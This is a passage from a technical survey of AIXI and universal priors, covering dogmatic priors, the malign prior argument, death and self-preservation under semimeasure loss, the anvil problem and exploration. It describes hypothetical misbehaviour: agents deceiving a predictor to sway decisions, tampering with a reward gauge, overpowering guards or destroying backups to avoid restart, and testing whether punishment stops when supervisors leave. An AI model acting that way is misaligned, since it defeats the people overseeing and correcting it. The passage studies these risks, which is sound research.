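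Other proposals replace the choice of universal machine with another choice. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code for describing machines. They think it's easier to argue that a code is natural, but they don't claim that this solves the problem. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't solve it either. Young proves that such averages, with arbitrary weights, give exactly the same class of priors as individual machines do. That class includes dogmatic priors, so the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of machine.

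A different remedy is to refute the bad beliefs before the agent starts making its own choices. One LessWrong commenter suggests that an operator override the agent's actions during a learning phase, to show it that deviating isn't fatal. Another objects that a prior might put a large weight on a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No learning phase that people would want to run could test that belief.

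### How much bias it takes

The theorem proves that bad universal priors exist, but not that any given prior is bad. An AIXI that measured the length of its programs in C++ might explore sensibly.

To estimate roughly how strong the bias has to be, suppose only two hypotheses matter, the ordinary one and the punishing one, and the shortest program for the punishing one is $k$ bits longer. An obedient agent then assigns the punishment a probability of $1/(1+2^k)$. It will leave a policy worth $v$ only for an alternative worth more than $v(1+2^{-k})$ under the ordinary hypothesis.

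| Punishing program | Probability of punishment | Needed to leave a policy worth 0.02 | Needed to leave a policy worth 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.891 |
| 4 bits longer | 6% | 0.021 | 0.946 |
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 0.023 | Nothing is enough |
| Same length | 50% | 0.04 | Nothing is enough |
| 5 bits shorter | 97% | 0.66 | Nothing is enough |
| 7 bits shorter | 99% | Nothing is enough | Nothing is enough |

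On an ordinary machine, the punishing program would probably be longer than the ordinary one, because it has to describe the policy and the punishment as well as the ordinary world. AIXI settles for a reward of 0.02 instead of 1 only on a machine where the punishing program is about 6 bits shorter. This supports the reply that such machines are artificial. But an agent that already earns 0.89 has less to gain from a change, so it keeps its policy even when the punishing program is 3 bits longer than the ordinary one. A sensible-looking machine might therefore still keep an agent that is doing well from ever looking for something better.

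A designer could use a dogmatic prior on purpose. If $\pi$ runs the pump honestly and earns 0.89, an AIXI with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ will not touch the gauge that measures its reward, so the argument that AIXI would tamper doesn't hold for every universal machine. But the designer would need a complete program for honest work in advance, and the agent would do no better than that program. If a long drought brought the expected reward from pumping below 0.01, the theorem would also no longer guarantee that the agent follows $\pi$, and it might tamper with the gauge.

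## Hypotheses that contain agents who want to sway the prediction

A dogmatic prior does harm because somebody chose a bad universal machine. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior could also go wrong on an ordinary machine. Some programs in the prior simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior. This argument, known as the malign prior argument, applies to Solomonoff's predictor as well as to AIXI, since both rely on the same kind of mixture.

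### The argument in six steps

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) imagines using the prior to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate either the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe, and then read off what the person types. The prior ignores running time, and the program that simulates the universe may well be the shortest because a universe can have a simpler starting state than a planet. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have simulated ours, and read the typing off their simulation.

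The argument that such programs matter goes as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate universes. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule.
2. Agents with goals evolve in some of these universes and gradually gain control over much of what happens there.
3. Some of the agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that a short program could produce their universe, so their own actions affect what universal priors predict.
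4. They search for places in other universes where someone uses a universal prior to make an important decision.
5. They work out what data that person has seen and write the same data wherever a short program is likely to read its output. The program that contains them then fits the data and keeps its weight.
6. When the important decision comes, they write something false that leads the person to decide in their favour.

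In Xu's example, the decision is which computer program to write and run next. The agents could use that decision to get a copy of themselves built in the other universe.

Step 5 depends on a program having to specify which part of its universe to output. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control this program's predictions by moving iron. The program is long and so has little weight, but agents who wanted influence would look for places to write that are simpler to specify.

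Xu argues that a program whose output is true for a million bits and then false needn't be longer than one whose output is always true. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, plus a rule for reading the output, and the agents who evolve there decide when to lie. But if the agents in different programs spread their lies evenly over a thousand moments, only a thousandth of the programs' combined weight supports a lie at any one moment.

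### How ten bits can decide the matter

Two programs that predict the data equally well keep the ratio of their starting weights, so the argument depends on which is shorter. The honest hypothesis is the shortest program that predicts the data without such agents. If the program that predicts the data through the simulators is $k$ bits longer, it has $2^{-k}$ times the honest hypothesis's weight. At 10 bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the weight and barely affects the predictions, while at 10 bits shorter it has about a thousand times the weight and almost entirely determines them.

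A rough formula for the difference is

$$k = d + o + w - s.$$

Here $d$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the simulators' universe compared with ours, $o$ is the number needed to specify where the program reads its output, and $w$ reflects how unlikely it is that suitable agents arise and decide to try to sway the prediction. The simulators save $s$ bits by imitating only data that matter.

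This saving, known as the anthropic update, arises because the honest hypothesis has to single out one camera or keyboard from everything in the universe, while the simulators can ignore all the places where nobody makes important decisions. Xu guesses that the simulators would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose universal machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough. Each factor of a thousand saves about 10 bits, so $s$ would be between 30 and 40 bits.

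Suppose the other three terms add up to 40 bits, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Saving $s$ | Simulators' route | Probability that the predictor gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 10 bits longer | 0.1% |
| 40 bits | The same length | 50% |
| 50 bits | 10 bits shorter | 99.9% |

Xu's two guesses already raise the probability from negligible to even odds. But all four terms are guesses, and no one has proved that agents of this kind exist in any short program or that $k$ is negative.

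Xu estimates how long a program for a universe with agents would be. Programmers have written the Game of Life in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life could fit into a square of 64 cells, or 8 bytes, and that the rule for reading the output takes 2 more. His total is about 16 bytes, within a range of 10 to 1,000. He compares this with the observations someone would have by the time they used the prior for an important decision, which he estimates would contain a megabyte or more of information. The comparison suggests that a program that fits the observations has plenty of room for agents. But the honest hypothesis has to fit the same observations, so the comparison doesn't show which program is shorter.

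### Why the predictor's own existence comes as a surprise

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He used to think there would be no attack, because if a universal prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too.

Conversations at a conference on agent foundations persuaded him that the prior contains a mistake people would not make. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but a universal prior doesn't include this assumption. Before any data arrives, the source could as easily be the inside of a star as a robot's camera, so the hypothesis that correctly describes the data's source needs extra bits to specify the robot. A hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers doesn't need most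 of those bits, because that interest already narrows down the possible sources.

Wyeth uses the name Predictoria for the universe where someone uses the prior, and Adversaria for the universe whose inhabitants want to influence Predictoria. He thinks the question comes down to whether specifying Adversaria's laws of physics takes more bits than pointing to the right planet in Predictoria. He doesn't know the answer, but he argues Adversaria can't have a large advantage. Its physics produces intelligent life, so a program of about the same length could define intelligence, and that definition would make it easy to point to the planet.

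Wyeth still has many reservations. Adversaria has to be simple and have a lot of computing power. It also has to produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. If there are several such universes, they may have to coordinate without being able to model each other well. Predictoria has to be computable and able to reason about Adversaria.

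Adversaria also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without a lie. There are at most $2^n$ moments with a description of exactly $n$ bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody is interfering, although Wyeth thinks this could take many years. His best guess is that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

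Xu calls the prior's notion of simplicity unintuitive because it ignores running time. In a long review under Xu's post, a reviewer replies that every powerful agent needs some preference for simple explanations, and attributes the problem instead to what the review calls Cartesianism. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses refer directly to its own actions and observations, as in the dualistic model behind AIXI. Each hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule that specifies which part of the world produces the agent's observations, and the simulators' hypotheses have simpler bridge rules. The agent must also be able to work out which civilisations tend to arise in simple universes.

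The review illustrates this with a being of godlike intelligence whom seven wizards have summoned to save their world. The being can explain the laws of that world without simulators, but it can't as easily explain why it experiences the world as the summoned being and not as a milkmaid. Simulators would explain this, because they would choose to simulate whoever makes the important decisions.

A commenter doubted that any such argument could make him more than 95 per cent confident that he was in a simulation. The reply was that he felt this way only because he didn't know the theory of such civilisations, which might explain, for example, the exact values of physical constants that nothing else explains. The commenter also suggested that an AI could stop and consult a person whenever its motives conflicted. The reply was that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never get anything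 done, and that if it tolerated some conflict, the simulators' hypotheses would win, because a Cartesian agent would consider them astronomically more likely than the truth. This last claim is hard to reconcile with Wyeth's view that Adversaria can't be far ahead. Wyeth at least gives a reason for a limit, but both arguments are informal, and the review leaves the formal analysis for later.

### Can the agents control the output?

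The simulated agents can't see what their program outputs. Michael Cohen argues in the discussion of *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* that this undermines their plan to sway the prediction. He imagines a simple machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Agents who knew everything else about the machine would still face $3^{80}$ possibilities, with no evidence for any of them. Their guess would be right with probability about $2^{-127}$, however intelligent they were.

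Christiano replies that the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, because only a tiny fraction of output rules would happen to read the data from a particular camera on Earth. Agents who want a program to read their data can write it in many places at once, for example in clumps of matter the size of stars, in experiments at unprecedented energies or through a quadrillion cameras. Christiano is very confident that many more output rules would pick up one of these signals than a camera that nobody built for this purpose. He admits that the camera on Earth has some advantages, because it comes earlier in history and less is happening around it.

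This answers the claim that ignorance makes the plan impossible, since $k$ depends on how much harder the agents' data are to find than the camera's. But Christiano's estimate of the agents' advantage is an intuition, and the whole argument depends on such estimates.

Cohen also asks why the agents would try to sway the prediction at all. Christiano suggests they could try with a probability of 1 per cent, which would add only 7 bits to $w$. Cohen objects that rational agents don't normally pursue a goal with a probability of 1 per cent just because it makes up 1 per cent of what they value. Christiano answers that randomising is only one of their options, which they would choose only if it gave them more influence, relative to what they gave up, than the others.

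An honest program could also use the anthropic update by restricting itself to data that people use for important decisions, without simulating any agents who might lie later. Christiano argued in 2016 that such a program would have to describe the universal prior, which would take more bits than describing a simple universe with agents in it. Cohen thinks programs that simulate agents have the same overhead. If he is right, the anthropic update does not favour them.

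Xu considers several other objections:

- A simple output rule might start reading at the first moment of the universe, long before any agents exist. Xu's reply is that the honest hypothesis also has to say when to start, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions.
- Simulating other universes uses computing power that the agents could spend on other goals. Xu replies that this is largely a fixed cost for influence over many universes, and that some civilisations may have computing power to spare.
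- Civilisations with opposing goals might cancel each other out. Xu replies that one simple universe may have most of the influence over any given decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent.

### Agents who cannot compute the prior

A more basic objection is that no program can compute a universal prior. Agents inside a program therefore can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. At best, they can simulate people who use an approximation. But a practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that must simulate a universe before predicting anything is extremely slow. The agents would then have little influence over the approximations that people might really use, although they would still influence the true prior.

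Defenders reply that the agents can influence a process without reproducing it. For example, if ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess which experts the government will trust and adjust their own advice without building a copy of the government. This shows that approximate knowledge is sometimes enough, but nobody has shown that it would be enough for the simulators, who have to predict a decision in another universe in some detail.

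A commenter on Wyeth's post describes a predictor that may avoid the objection. It considers only programs of up to $N$ bits that run for at most $T$ steps, and gives them all the same starting weight. This predictor is computable, so agents could in principle compute what it will do. But a similar objection still applies, because the agents would live inside one of the predictor's programs and have to finish within $T$ steps, while running the whole predictor takes roughly $2^N \times T$ steps. At $N = 100$, they would need a shortcut that made the calculation about $10^{30}$ times faster.

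The commenter proposed this predictor as evidence that such methods are safe, because its errors are bounded. If an efficient honest predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify, the bounded predictor's total loss can exceed the honest one's by at most about 1,000 bits. But a forecast that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds only about 10 bits of loss, so the bound allows a hundred such forecasts. A reply in the same discussion points out that agents with goals could choose when to make them.

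The simulators can't lie often, because every exposed lie lowers their weight. This protects someone who only wants good forecasts on average, but it may not protect an agent that takes an irreversible action because of a single false forecast. If the lie is that the agent will be punished for refusing, an agent that obeys will never discover that it was false, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

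### The same argument without a universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, says that the part of the argument about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing". In his more general version, an AI believes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators want to influence the decisions of AIs like itself. The AI could reach this belief without using a universal prior, and it may then do what the simulators want because it expects them to reward it.

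In Matolcsi's story, an AI called the Oracle gives a planet to aliens, and a farmer who lives there asks why it betrayed them. The Oracle answers that it thinks they are in a simulation created to influence Oracles in other universes. Matolcsi accepts that people might agree with the Oracle's decision if they also thought they were probably in such a simulation. But the Oracle's probability of being in one may be very different from theirs, because simulators have much more reason to simulate an Oracle that makes important decisions than a farmer who doesn't.

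If Matolcsi is right, replacing the universal prior would not remove the problem, because his version of the argument doesn't depend on program length. But his version is no easier to check. Checking it would require estimates of how many civilisations run such simulations and what they want from them, and we have no data on either.

Some people accept the argument but doubt that it matters. Charlie Steiner called his 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Xu says that the argument may be irrelevant to the real world because the prior is so hard to compute. However, he notes that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about neural networks, which have their own implicit prior.

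### Proposed cures

An obvious fix is to penalise running time. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that runs a thousand times longer loses about 10 bits. The simulators need time to evolve, learn physics and simulate other universes. If this makes their program a million times slower than the honest one, it loses 20 bits, which would decide the outcome in some rows of the table but not in others. An honest hypothesis that simulates the universe is also penalised for most of its own running time.

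Xu warns that a universe with very fast agents might still win. He also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a penalty on time doesn't remove all wasteful computation. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Finding an efficient network can take longer than finding a wasteful one, so the fastest program overall may use a wasteful one, whose unnecessary computation could then serve other goals.

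A much harsher penalty could halve a program's weight with every step. This would exclude programs that simulate civilisations, but it would also exclude most serious scientific models, because a program that needed 1,000 extra steps would have its weight reduced by a factor of 2^1,000.

Xu also suggests choosing the universal machine at random, for example by making it depend on very precise historical data. The simulators couldn't know which machine to target without simulating that history. If this removed 30 of the 40 bits they save in the middle row of the table, their route would become 30 bits longer than the honest one, and its probability would fall from 50 per cent to about one in a billion. Unlike the speed prior, this approach directly targets the anthropic update. It fails if some simulators can reproduce the history cheaply, or if civilisations can coordinate to cover all possible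 machines.

AIXI can't adopt a policy of ignoring simulators, even though they would have no reason to simulate it if they knew it would ignore them. It will obey them if its beliefs imply that obeying leads to higher expected reward. The discussion of Wyeth's post includes a more general objection to relying on refusal, which is that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can choose how to act, and that model comes from the prior.

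The review under Xu's post favours a deeper change, giving up Cartesian hypotheses. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses a predictor of this kind, called a naturalised inductor because it treats itself as part of the universe. The proposal gives more weight to inductors whose decisions influence a large part of the universe, so the honest hypothesis needs fewer bits to point to an important decision-maker. But the designer has to define importance in advance. If the definition is wrong, aliens could gain influence by building "zoo Earths" and giving them access to a region that only seems important.

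A cautious system could also ask for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree, as some imitation learners do. This catches a manipulated prediction only if the correct hypothesis is still among the leading ones. If the system ignores every hypothesis with less than a billionth of the top hypothesis's weight, the simulators' hypothesis can lead by about 30 bits before the correct one is ignored. That may be enough if Wyeth is right that the simulators can't be far ahead, but no practical threshold would work against an astronomical lead.

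## Death, self-preservation and the missing self-model

A program in the universal prior can stop producing output, either because it halts or because it gets stuck in an endless calculation. No general procedure can find all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses, and its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Under this interpretation, AIXI can foresee its own death, but subtracting a constant from its rewards can make it seek death, and every danger it survives makes it more confident that it is safe. The interpretation doesn't settle whether AIXI would connect death with damage to its own hardware.

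### The missing probability

A semimeasure is a function that assigns probabilities but may leave some unassigned. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the probabilities of the possible percepts satisfy $\sum_e \nu(e \mid ha) \le 1$. The semimeasure loss is the shortfall:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

If $\nu$ gives a probability of 0.6 to the tank filling and 0.3 to it staying empty, and no other percept is possible, the loss is 0.1.

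In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this loss as the probability of death. A policy maps a history that ends with a percept to an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

AIXI's formula has no explicit term for death, but it implicitly assigns death a value. Martin and colleagues show this by adding a percept with reward 0, which arrives with the missing probability needed to make the percept probabilities add up to 1, and then repeats forever. Every policy keeps its old value because the new terms in the sum are all zero. AIXI therefore behaves exactly as if death meant a reward of 0 forever.

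### How a change of scale can make the agent seek death

Martin and colleagues start with the informed agent, which knows the true probability of death after each action. With rewards between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death. They prove that the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a positive value. It may still risk death for a higher reward. An agent that can earn 0.89 per cycle safely, or 1 per cycle after one dangerous step, takes the step if the chance of death is below 11 per cent.

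If all rewards are negative, the result is reversed, and the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally changes nothing. If the agent can't die, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. If it can die, the new value is

$$V^\pi + c\,S^\pi,$$

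where $S^\pi$ is the share of the discounted future that the agent expects to live through under policy $\pi$. A negative $c$ therefore costs the most under the policies that keep the agent alive longest.

In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the agent receives it. With $\gamma = 0.5$, always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the risky one about 0.47, so the agent switches to the risky action. Both rewards are still positive, so the agent still does better by surviving, but it now loses less by dying.

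Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as a parameter that sets a universal agent's drive to preserve itself. A designer who rescales the rewards for convenience could change this drive by accident.

### A built-in incentive to stop

A designer could also change it on purpose. Bostrom and others have discussed tripwires, conditions that shut an AI system down if it violates them. Martin and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a condition that a sufficiently intelligent agent couldn't get around. They tentatively suggest giving the agent negative rewards instead, which wouldn't require anyone to specify or enforce a condition. The agent would want to destroy itself, and would do so once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself into a superintelligence.

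They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. If the off switch is easy to reach, the agent will use it before doing any useful work. If people guard the switch, the agent has a reason to overpower them or frighten them into using it. It may also have a reason to stop anyone from restarting it with its memory intact, because its percepts and the negative rewards would then resume. Destroying its backups or attacking the people who could rebuild it would help prevent a restart.

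The exact range of rewards matters too. If rewards run from $-1$ to 0 and the agent takes control of its reward signal, it can give itself 0 forever. That is worth the same as death, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose death. To keep that incentive, the designer would have to set the highest possible reward below zero, for example at $-0.1$.

These results apply to an agent that knows what will kill it. AIXI has to learn this, and it can't learn it from its own death.

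### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

Suppose the pump is on an unstable riverbank, and each cycle there kills the agent with probability 0.1. AIXI's hypotheses include this dangerous environment and a deathless version of it, which predicts the same percepts but scales their probabilities up so that they add to 1. The dangerous version assigns each percept only 0.9 times the probability that the deathless version does, so each cycle the agent survives there multiplies the odds of the dangerous version by 0.9. If the odds start even, AIXI gives the dangerous version a probability of about 0.5 per cent after 50 cycles.

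Giving the true hypothesis more initial weight only delays this. If the deathless version takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts with about a thousandth of the true hypothesis's weight but equals it after 66 cycles.

Martin and colleagues prove that the odds never move in favour of the dangerous version, whatever the agent observes. The only event that could favour it is the agent's death, after which the agent can't update its beliefs. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero as its history grows.

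Each step is correct Bayesian reasoning. If a million agents start in the dangerous environment and another million in the deathless one, about 5,000 of the first million are still running after 50 cycles. A survivor that doesn't know which group it belongs to should therefore put the chance that it is in the dangerous environment at about 0.5 per cent. But the 5,000 in the dangerous environment still face a 10 per cent chance of death in every cycle.

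This can change which risks AIXI takes. Suppose it can pump from safe ground for 0.89 per cycle or from the riverbank for 0.95. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying on the riverbank is worth 0.95 if the bank is harmless and about 0.08 if it is dangerous, so AIXI chooses the riverbank once its belief in the danger falls below 6.9 per cent. If it starts at even odds, it prefers safe ground. But if its operators make it work on the riverbank for 25 cycles and it survives, its belief drops to 6.7 per cent and it stays on the riverbank by choice, whereas the informed agent would leave as soon as it could.

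AIXI can stay cautious about a particular danger. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that starts out sufficiently afraid of the cliff never jumps. As long as it stays away, it perceives the same things whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, so its belief about the jump doesn't change. It can become certain that it will live forever because it won't jump, while still believing that a jump could kill it.

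### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter suggest reading the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. A program that gets stuck may just be a bad predictor of a world that carries on.

In the earlier example, the tank fills with probability 0.6 and stays empty with probability 0.3. If the missing 0.1 represents ignorance, the true probability that the tank fills could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a credal set. They value a policy by its Choquet integral, which in this case equals the lowest expected return under any distribution in the set.

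In the example with the safe and risky actions, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst future that could follow a missing percept gives a reward of 1 per cycle, not 0. The table shows how this affects the value of the risky action, and what happens when every reward shifts by the same amount.

| Safe and risky reward | Value of always choosing safe | Value of always choosing risky, if missing means death | Value of always choosing risky, if missing means ignorance |
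|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| $-2$ and $-1$ | $-2$ | $-0.33$ | $-1.67$ |

The agent's choice depends on the shift under the death reading, but under the ignorance reading it is the same in every row, because the worst possible future shifts along with everything else. The ignorance reading also means the agent is no longer suicidal when rewards range from $-1$ to 0. It avoids the missing probability because the worst case is a reward of $-1$ forever.

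But the ignorance reading can be fatal. If the missing probability in the first row really is the probability of death, the agent chooses the risky action because it counts on a reward of at least 1 per cycle even for cycles after its death.

AIXI with the usual rewards, between 0 and 1, acts the same way under either reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, each policy has the same value under both readings. The worst future then gives a reward of 0 forever, just as death does.

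The ignorance reading has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the value of a policy from below even when rewards can be negative, which isn't generally possible under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter are cautious about their proposal, because ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst and a well-justified way of normalising the probabilities might be better. Solomonoff's method does roughly this by ignoring the programs that make no prediction and rescaling the others to add up to 1. An agent that used it would give death zero probability.

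### The anvil problem

Neither reading covers the machine AIXI runs on. According to *Anvil Problem*, a short reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its cut-down version AIXI*tl* would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither agent can represent an outside event that changes its own computation.

This follows from AIXI's definition, which puts the agent outside the world and assumes it will always go on choosing the best action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Ring and Orseau avoided this problem in their survival result by making the agent's code part of the environment.

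Suppose river water cools the computer that runs the pump agent. The agent could raise its reward from 0.89 to 0.90 by diverting this water into the tank. AIXI may correctly predict that the chips will melt, and even what a temperature sensor on them will show. But it has no hypothesis in which melted chips change how it chooses its next action.

AIXI could still leave the cooling water alone. Some of its hypotheses predict that percepts will stop, or that the reward will fall to 0, once the chips melt. These give the right advice without representing the agent's computation, so what matters is how much weight they have. Suppose the shortest such program is $k$ bits longer than the shortest program in which the damage is harmless, and no other hypothesis matters. AIXI diverts the water if

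$$2^{-k} < \frac{0.01}{0.89},$$

which means that $k$ is 7 or more. If the diversion would raise the reward all the way to 1, 4 bits would be enough. If it brought no gain, AIXI would have no reason to divert the water however large $k$ was. AIXI explores only for the sake of reward, so it won't drop an anvil on itself *just* to see what happens. It needs some hypothesis in which the damage pays.

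Such hypotheses are easy to imagine. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B suggests that an AIXI whose camera lens sometimes gets dirty might expect to see more clearly once the camera is gone. He compares this to people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that death frees it.

### Can training teach AIXI to protect itself?

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between its author and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia proposes several repairs:

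| Proposed repair | Rob B's objection |
|---|---|
| Attach a scanner to the agent's own transistors | AIXI would predict the readings but still assume that its memory and choices were safe |
| Punish the agent a little whenever it approaches a danger | It would learn to fear the dangers its supervisors notice, and might test whether the punishment stops when they leave |
| Delete every hypothesis in which reward continues after a sign of imminent death | The designer would have to list everything the agent might see just before it dies |
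| Start the agent's life in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there | The false belief might spread to other subjects, or experience might refute it |
| Add a symbol for death that nothing else can follow | A program that uses a symbol never seen before is longer than one that doesn't |

The last objection is the most important, because AIXI's hypotheses already include programs that stop. Rob B thinks these programs are too complex to matter, since the simplest program that fits a long history of percepts will usually go on producing percepts. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should expect 2 and then perhaps an endless series of zeros. Rob B answers that an agent's experience before a fatal accident rarely looks like a countdown, and that every punishment the agent has experienced so far has eventually ended.

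This seems right for an agent that has never seen anything break. But if an AIXI has often watched machines go silent when they overheat, and has lost one of its own sensors this way, predicting that its other sensors will fail too may be simpler than making an exception for them. Rob B's argument doesn't establish how large $k$ would be after such training. A commenter suggests connecting several AIXI*tl* machines so that each receives the others' percepts, and then crushing one of them. The rest would receive garbage from it and might learn to avoid anvils. A prediction about all machines of that kind, including the one the agent sees in the mirror, might be enough to keep it away from anvils, even though a twin's destruction is just one more percept and doesn't end the agent's own input.

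Rob B also argues that a better design must be possible, since people don't drop anvils on their own heads. One parent replied that their children would have made this kind of mistake if nobody had watched them.

*Anvil Problem* mentions a different patch, which redefines what AIXI does when its past actions aren't the ones it would have chosen. Suppose engineers harmlessly interfere with its chip, so that it chooses the left lever but its arm pulls the right one. Ordinary AIXI treats the recorded action as its own choice and learns nothing about the chip. A patched agent could compare what it would have chosen with what its arm did. It could then learn that interfering with the chip changes what its arm does, and infer that an anvil dropped on the chip might stop it from acting at all. This would give it a reason to protect the chip, though it still wouldn't believe that the chip makes its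 choices.

### Putting the agent's actions inside its model

Wyeth and Hutter test the most direct way of removing the boundary between agent and world. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor on the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same program has to predict both. Like the self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. It could therefore, in principle, learn what causes its actions, including the state of its chips.

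Critics had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it fails in a very simple environment, which we can picture as a lamp that lights exactly when the agent pulls the right lever. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule, but joint AIXI never does for some uncomputable sequences of pulls. On those sequences, the probability it gives to the correct state of the lamp falls below some fixed level under 1 infinitely often.

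Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic environment. So in the long run, the correct forecast falls short of 1 because of the missing probability, not because joint AIXI expects the wrong state of the lamp, which rescaling wouldn't fix. If the missing probability is read as the chance of death, joint AIXI would keep expecting that it might be about to die, no matter how often it survived. Ordinary AIXI has the opposite problem on the riverbank, where surviving makes it too confident.

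The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the agent's actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce the adversary's sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also don't know whether rescaling works when the environment is random, though they think it unlikely. Meulemans and colleagues add that joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute to be one of its own hypotheses, so it may lack a grain of truth about its own history. Neither paper proves that AIXI would destroy itself.

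Wyeth and Hutter prefer versions of AIXI that use a reflective oracle, because these can consider environments that contain agents like themselves. Such agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how they would reason about upgrading their own hardware. *AIXI Agent foundations* introduces a series of posts about such questions and predicts that many of AIXI's supposed limitations can be repaired within the theory or don't arise in practice.

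In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) make a more radical change: the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

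Even partial damage is a problem if it affects the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring let the environment alter what the agent remembers, and show that in some environments only an agent that acts randomly can be optimal. None of AIXI's hypotheses allows its recorded history to be false, so if someone forged the log of its past rewards, AIXI would update on the forgery.

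## Exploration, traps and deferring to a mentor

AIXI can miss valuable rewards forever because it stops exploring once it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward. For example, never jumping off a cliff is sensible if the fall is deadly, but if the fall is harmless and something valuable lies at the bottom, AIXI never gets it. Agents that explore enough to find the best policy in every computable environment have a worse problem, because they eventually destroy themselves if they keep getting the chance. A safer design leaves exploration to a trusted mentor and judges each plan by the worst outcome that the agent still considers plausible.

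### When AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would, on average over time, come to act as well as possible in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can fall short of this whatever fixed prior it uses. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, explain that the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

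*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the rest to later cycles. At $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, so exploring is better than always taking the first action.

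Now suppose the agent tries the second action in cycle 100 and gets 0. The probability that it will ever pay is now 1/103, so another attempt is worth at most

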